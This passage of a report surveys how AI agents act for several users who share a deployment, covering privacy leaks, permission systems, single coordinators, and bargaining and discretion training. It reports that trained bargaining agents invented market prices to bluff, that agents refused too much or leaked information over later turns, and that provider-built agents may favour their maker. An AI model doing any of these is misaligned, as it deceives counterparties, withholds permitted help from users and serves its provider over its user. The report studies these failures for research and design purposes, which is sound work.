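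Protection also weakened over several turns, because the other agent could adapt after a refusal and because information came out incidentally. Suppose Ana's agent refuses to say whether she has a medical appointment. When later asked for other times, it might offer "any time after she gets back from the hospital", a leak that a test with a single question would miss.

The study also found that the relationship between the two owners changed the results, and that refusing too much became a more common failure than leaking. Refusing too much harms users in a shared deployment. In *CalBench*, the agent that seldom mentioned its user's constraints left that user with the most avoidable inconvenience.

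A stricter approach is to control where data can go without relying on the model's judgement. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) built GAAP, an environment for running agents, to guarantee users' privacy even if the model or its provider is untrustworthy. It analyses how private data would move through the code an agent writes for a task. Users still have to decide what to share, but GAAP remembers their decisions and applies them to later requests.

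### Too many questions for the user

Users differ in what they want to share, so an operator can't write one policy that suits everyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets agents send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule blocks a user who wants to book through a specialist travel service, and it is too permissive for a user who never wants to share those details.

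Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions. They looked for low user effort, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that always gives the same answer. No system fully had all three. Of the 12 that kept user effort low, five also had predictable enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either interrupted the user often or relied on another AI model to review actions, with little explanation of how that model decided. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT controls in agent mode.

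Asking users for permission more often doesn't necessarily give them more control, since people who are asked too often tend to approve more than they should. Software could instead learn to predict what a user would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people what data an assistant should share in situations involving health, money, entertainment and other matters. Participants often allowed too much or too little, but their choices were fairly consistent within a situation and often similar to other people's.

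Wu and colleagues used both patterns to build a system that predicted a person's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.9% for people whose earlier decisions it hadn't seen, and even one to four earlier queries clearly improved it. Limiting the system to high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but left the remaining decisions to the user.

At 85.1% accuracy, an agent that made 20 decisions about a user's data would get about three wrong. Wrongly withholding a phone number may only delay a booking, but nobody can take back a diagnosis that the agent has sent to an employer. It is therefore better to use the predictions for minor details and have the agent ask the user before sharing anything sensitive. The participants were also responding to imaginary situations, and they might choose differently if refusing meant losing a real booking.

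### One coordinator for everyone

A single coordinator avoids the contest in which Ana's and Ben's agents both request ten hours, but it must serve people who want different things. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe its task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

Σ *wᵢ* × *Uᵢ*(*a*)

among the actions that the rules allow. *Uᵢ* is the benefit to user *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight that user's benefit receives. Someone outside the system sets the weights.

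Current models aren't designed to serve several people at once. In the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested, everything people write arrives under one "user" label, so the developer has to add names to the text and hope the model keeps track of them. Companies also usually train models to satisfy one person at a time.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in three situations. In the first, users gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to follow the one with more authority. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asked for help continuing it. In the second, the model guarded confidential information, such as salaries, from people who pretended to have permission. In the third, it arranged a meeting by asking each person when they were free.

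Putting one model in charge removes the competition between agents but adds new ways to fail. In the *Muses-Bench* tests, models often failed to keep to the right priorities when instructions conflicted, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. When arranging meetings, they sometimes settled on a time before they had asked everyone. According to a summary of the tests, Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall average at 85.6%, but no model scored above 64.8% on meetings. Grok 3 Mini scored 99.6% for privacy but only 60.1% for helping people who had permission.

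Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, leave the language to the model but hand the decisions about authority to ordinary software. Their system has four parts:

1. A gatekeeper reads each user's permissions from a declared policy before any model runs.
2. A planner ranks the users' requests and decides which to grant or refuse. (Fan and colleagues call it the "Mediator", but it doesn't depend on agents choosing to delegate.)
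3. A separate copy of the model writes to each user and sees only that user's conversation, so one user can't slip instructions into another's.
4. A checker searches each reply for information that its recipient may not have, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds any.

In the second test, the system prevented leaks in every attack with four models. It also raised the usefulness score by 0.28 to 0.39 and instruction-following accuracy by up to 48.9 percentage points. It may not prevent every leak outside the test, because the checker looks for particular words and phrases and could miss a salary described in a way its designers hadn't anticipated.

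The question of who sets the priorities is especially clear in Harness-MU, which calculates users' weights from their ranks. If Ana has rank 3 and Ben rank 9, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75 when proportional to rank, and 0.1 and 0.9 when proportional to the square of rank. Harness-MU also treats the core goals of the highest-ranked users as unbreakable, whereas everyone else's count only through the weights.

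For the computing pool, these rules would guarantee Ben's three hours but not Ana's six. If each hour were equally valuable to both users, the coordinator would give Ben all ten, because each hour would add 0.75 to the total if it went to him and only 0.25 if it went to her. If Ana and Ben had the same rank, the rules would guarantee both requirements, which together take nine of the ten hours.

Employees may accept ranks set by their employer. Strangers who share a clinic's website have no such hierarchy, so the operator would have to choose one, perhaps by medical need or by who asked first. Yang and colleagues test only whether models follow priorities that someone has already set. An operator that wants to protect every user could treat all requirements as unbreakable when they can all be met, and use publicly stated entitlements when they can't. Users would still have a reason to exaggerate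 their requirements, unless the rule were strategy-proof or users had to provide evidence.

### Training agents to bargain harder

Where each user keeps their own agent, its developer can train it to represent the user better. Hua and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, in six kinds of practice negotiation, using a method they call SocialRL. After each negotiation, the model received a score from 0 to 1 for what it had achieved for its user, and training made the choices that led to high scores more likely. For the two haggling games, the model first learned by imitating examples, because it rarely tried low opening offers on its own.

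Training on one of these games, in which the model buys a product, changed its behaviour dramatically.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First offer, as a share of the most the user would pay | 96% | 36% |
| First messages that revealed the user's limit or budget | 62% | Almost none |
| Buyer's average share of the gain | 17% | 84% |

Across all six games, the versions trained for each game averaged 0.62, up from 0.39 and about the same as the much larger GPT-4.1.

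In the haggling games, this improvement comes at the other side's expense. A buyer who averages 84% of the gain leaves the seller with at most 16%. If the seller is also an ordinary person with an agent, the training has moved money from one user to another.

Training on the calendar game had a second drawback. Hua and colleagues compared the trained model with one trained only on buying products. The calendar training raised the share of negotiations in which the user got the best available slot from 16% to 38%, but lowered the share that produced any meeting from 92% to 74%. A negotiation scored zero if it failed or if the other person got their favourite slot. Subtracting the failed negotiations from the zero scores shows that the other person got their favourite slot in about 55% of negotiations before the training and 9% afterwards.

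The trained agents also made things up. In the other haggling game, they cited prices of similar items although they had no information about market prices. Hua and colleagues call this a limitation. The method encourages it because the score depends only on the result, so a bluff that lowers the price counts as a success.

Training doesn't always hurt the other side. In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, two people can both do well if they value the items differently. A model that had only imitated examples failed to reach a deal in 4.5% of these negotiations, compared with 0.5% for the fully trained version. A failed negotiation gives neither person anything, so some of this improvement probably benefited both.

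The scoring could also take more account of the other person. In the games about dividing items, the score rises most steeply around the best result the agent could get from a fair division, meaning one that is Pareto-optimal and leaves neither person preferring the other's items. The score keeps rising beyond that point, but a developer could cap it there so that the agent would gain nothing by taking more. Some users would consider such an agent less loyal.

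### Training agents to keep secrets

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines loyalty more narrowly, as controlling information. A loyal agent doesn't reveal facts that the other side could exploit, and doesn't let the other side's unsupported claims change its decisions.

To teach the first skill, they had a second model play the other side. It saw only the conversation and tried to work out the user's private facts. A third model then judged how much it had recovered and how useful the agent's reply had been. The agent's reward was

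*U* − 0.5 × *L*

where *U* is usefulness and *L* is leakage, both between 0 and 1. More sensitive facts count for more. Suppose Ana is negotiating a lease, and her maximum rent has a weight of 3 and her moving deadline a weight of 2. A reply that reveals only the deadline has a leakage of 2/5, or 0.4. If its usefulness is 0.67, the reward is 0.47. An equally useful reply that revealed neither fact would earn 0.67.

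Refusing to say anything would avoid leaks but earn nothing for usefulness. In the results, leakage fell while usefulness rose.

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 had 11% leakage and 66% usefulness without this training. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B kept more than four-fifths of their reduction in leakage when Huang and colleagues tested them against an opponent not used in training.

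To teach the second skill, they had the agents choose between options, such as investments, after reading material that included false endorsements or invented urgency. The agents earned the highest reward for choosing the right option for reasons supported by genuine evidence. Marin-8B's share of correct choices rose from 52% to 80%. Qwen3-4B's rose from 54% to 66%, but prompting the untrained model to reason about loyalty raised its share to 73%.

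This sort of loyalty can also cost the other side money. If Ana's agent hides her maximum rent, the landlord will probably get less. But the landlord had no right to that information, and someone who invents an endorsement has no right to profit from it, so these losses are easier to justify than those caused by an agent that bluffs.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had replaced leaks with lies. They sampled 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. They excluded situations where the law requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. An agent in real use would need separate rules for these situations.

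If every user's agent gets better at bargaining, the advantages may largely cancel out, as Anthropic's estimates for Project Deal suggest. More negotiations could also fail if agents on both sides make extreme first offers and rarely give way. Training agents to be discreet seems safer for a shared deployment, as long as they still reveal enough to find a deal.

### Duties for the companies behind the agents

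Neither mandates nor bargaining skills help much if an agent favours the company that made it. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against others, or whether advertising affects its recommendations.

When a person acts for someone else, the law usually imposes a duty of loyalty. Software can't owe that duty, because it isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. US law treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two people's software can form a contract even if neither person reviewed the contract. Ana may therefore be bound by a deal her agent makes, even though the agent owes her no legal duty of loyalty.

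The duty won't automatically fall on the developer either. In the traditional law of agency, the person being represented must control what the agent does, and users don't control AI companies. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that legislators or regulators would have to create the duty. They propose four obligations for developers and for companies that offer agents to the public:

1. Disclose payments and partnerships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
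2. Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only for the user's task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

According to the brief, disclosure isn't enough by itself. A user who learns that a travel agent earns commissions still can't see the cheaper hotel it left out. Lawsuits by users wouldn't be enough either, because each user would lose little and might never notice. The brief therefore also calls for companies to report serious incidents to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

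Existing laws cover parts of this. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bans certain large platforms from favouring their own products, and the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the FTC and ban agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense. The bill was still a discussion draft in August.

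The third obligation matters especially when one company provides both Ana's and Ben's agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it to the rule that a lawyer can't use one client's information to benefit another. The company would breach this obligation if it used information from Ana's agent about her maximum price to help Ben's agent bargain. It could represent both Ana and Ben if it kept their information separate.

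However, a duty of loyalty to one's own user does not protect anyone else. If Ben's provider owes loyalty only to Ben, it has no reason to stop his agent from flooding the clinic's website, so the operator still has to limit how many requests each agent can send.

### Should users know how good their agents are?

Project Deal showed that people with weaker agents can get worse prices without noticing. An operator could publish how each agent performs in standard tests, separately for buying and selling, since many models are better at one than the other. Users could then choose a better agent or avoid haggling. But if the operator also told agents which model they were facing, a strong agent could bargain harder against a weak one. Giving each user information about only their own agent would be safer.

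The operator could also give everyone the same agent. This prevents richer users from buying a better one, but it doesn't guarantee equal results, as Liang and Xu found when Qwen3-Max bargained against itself, so the operator would have to test the agent in both roles. Users would also no longer be able to choose an agent they trusted.

The operator can also make bargaining skill matter less. With fixed prices, for example, a weak agent pays the same as a strong one, though the seller's price might suit neither buyer. Strategy-proof rules also help somewhat, since telling the truth takes no bargaining skill.

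| Design | Preferences it can protect | Entitlements it can protect | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | Price caps, dates, number of purchases | A veto over purchases outside the terms | A blocked task can strand the user |
| Reservation by the operator's software | Minimum amounts, such as Ana's six hours | A guaranteed share | The reserved amounts must fit together |
| Disclosure rules and separate memories | Wishes about who learns what | Control of private information | Agents may refuse too much |
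| One coordinator with declared priorities | Requirements that fit together | Any share or access right in the policy | Someone must set the priorities |
| Training in bargaining | A better price or time | None | The other user may pay for it |
| Training in discretion | Decisions based on genuine evidence | Control of private information, without a guarantee | Some leaks remain |
| Legal duties for providers | Advice that puts the user first | Use of data only for the user's task; approval of high-stakes actions | Breaches are hard to see, and other users get no protection |
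| Published test results or the same agent for all | An informed choice of agent, if results are public | Equal quality of representation, if everyone has the same agent | Buyers and sellers may still do unequally well |
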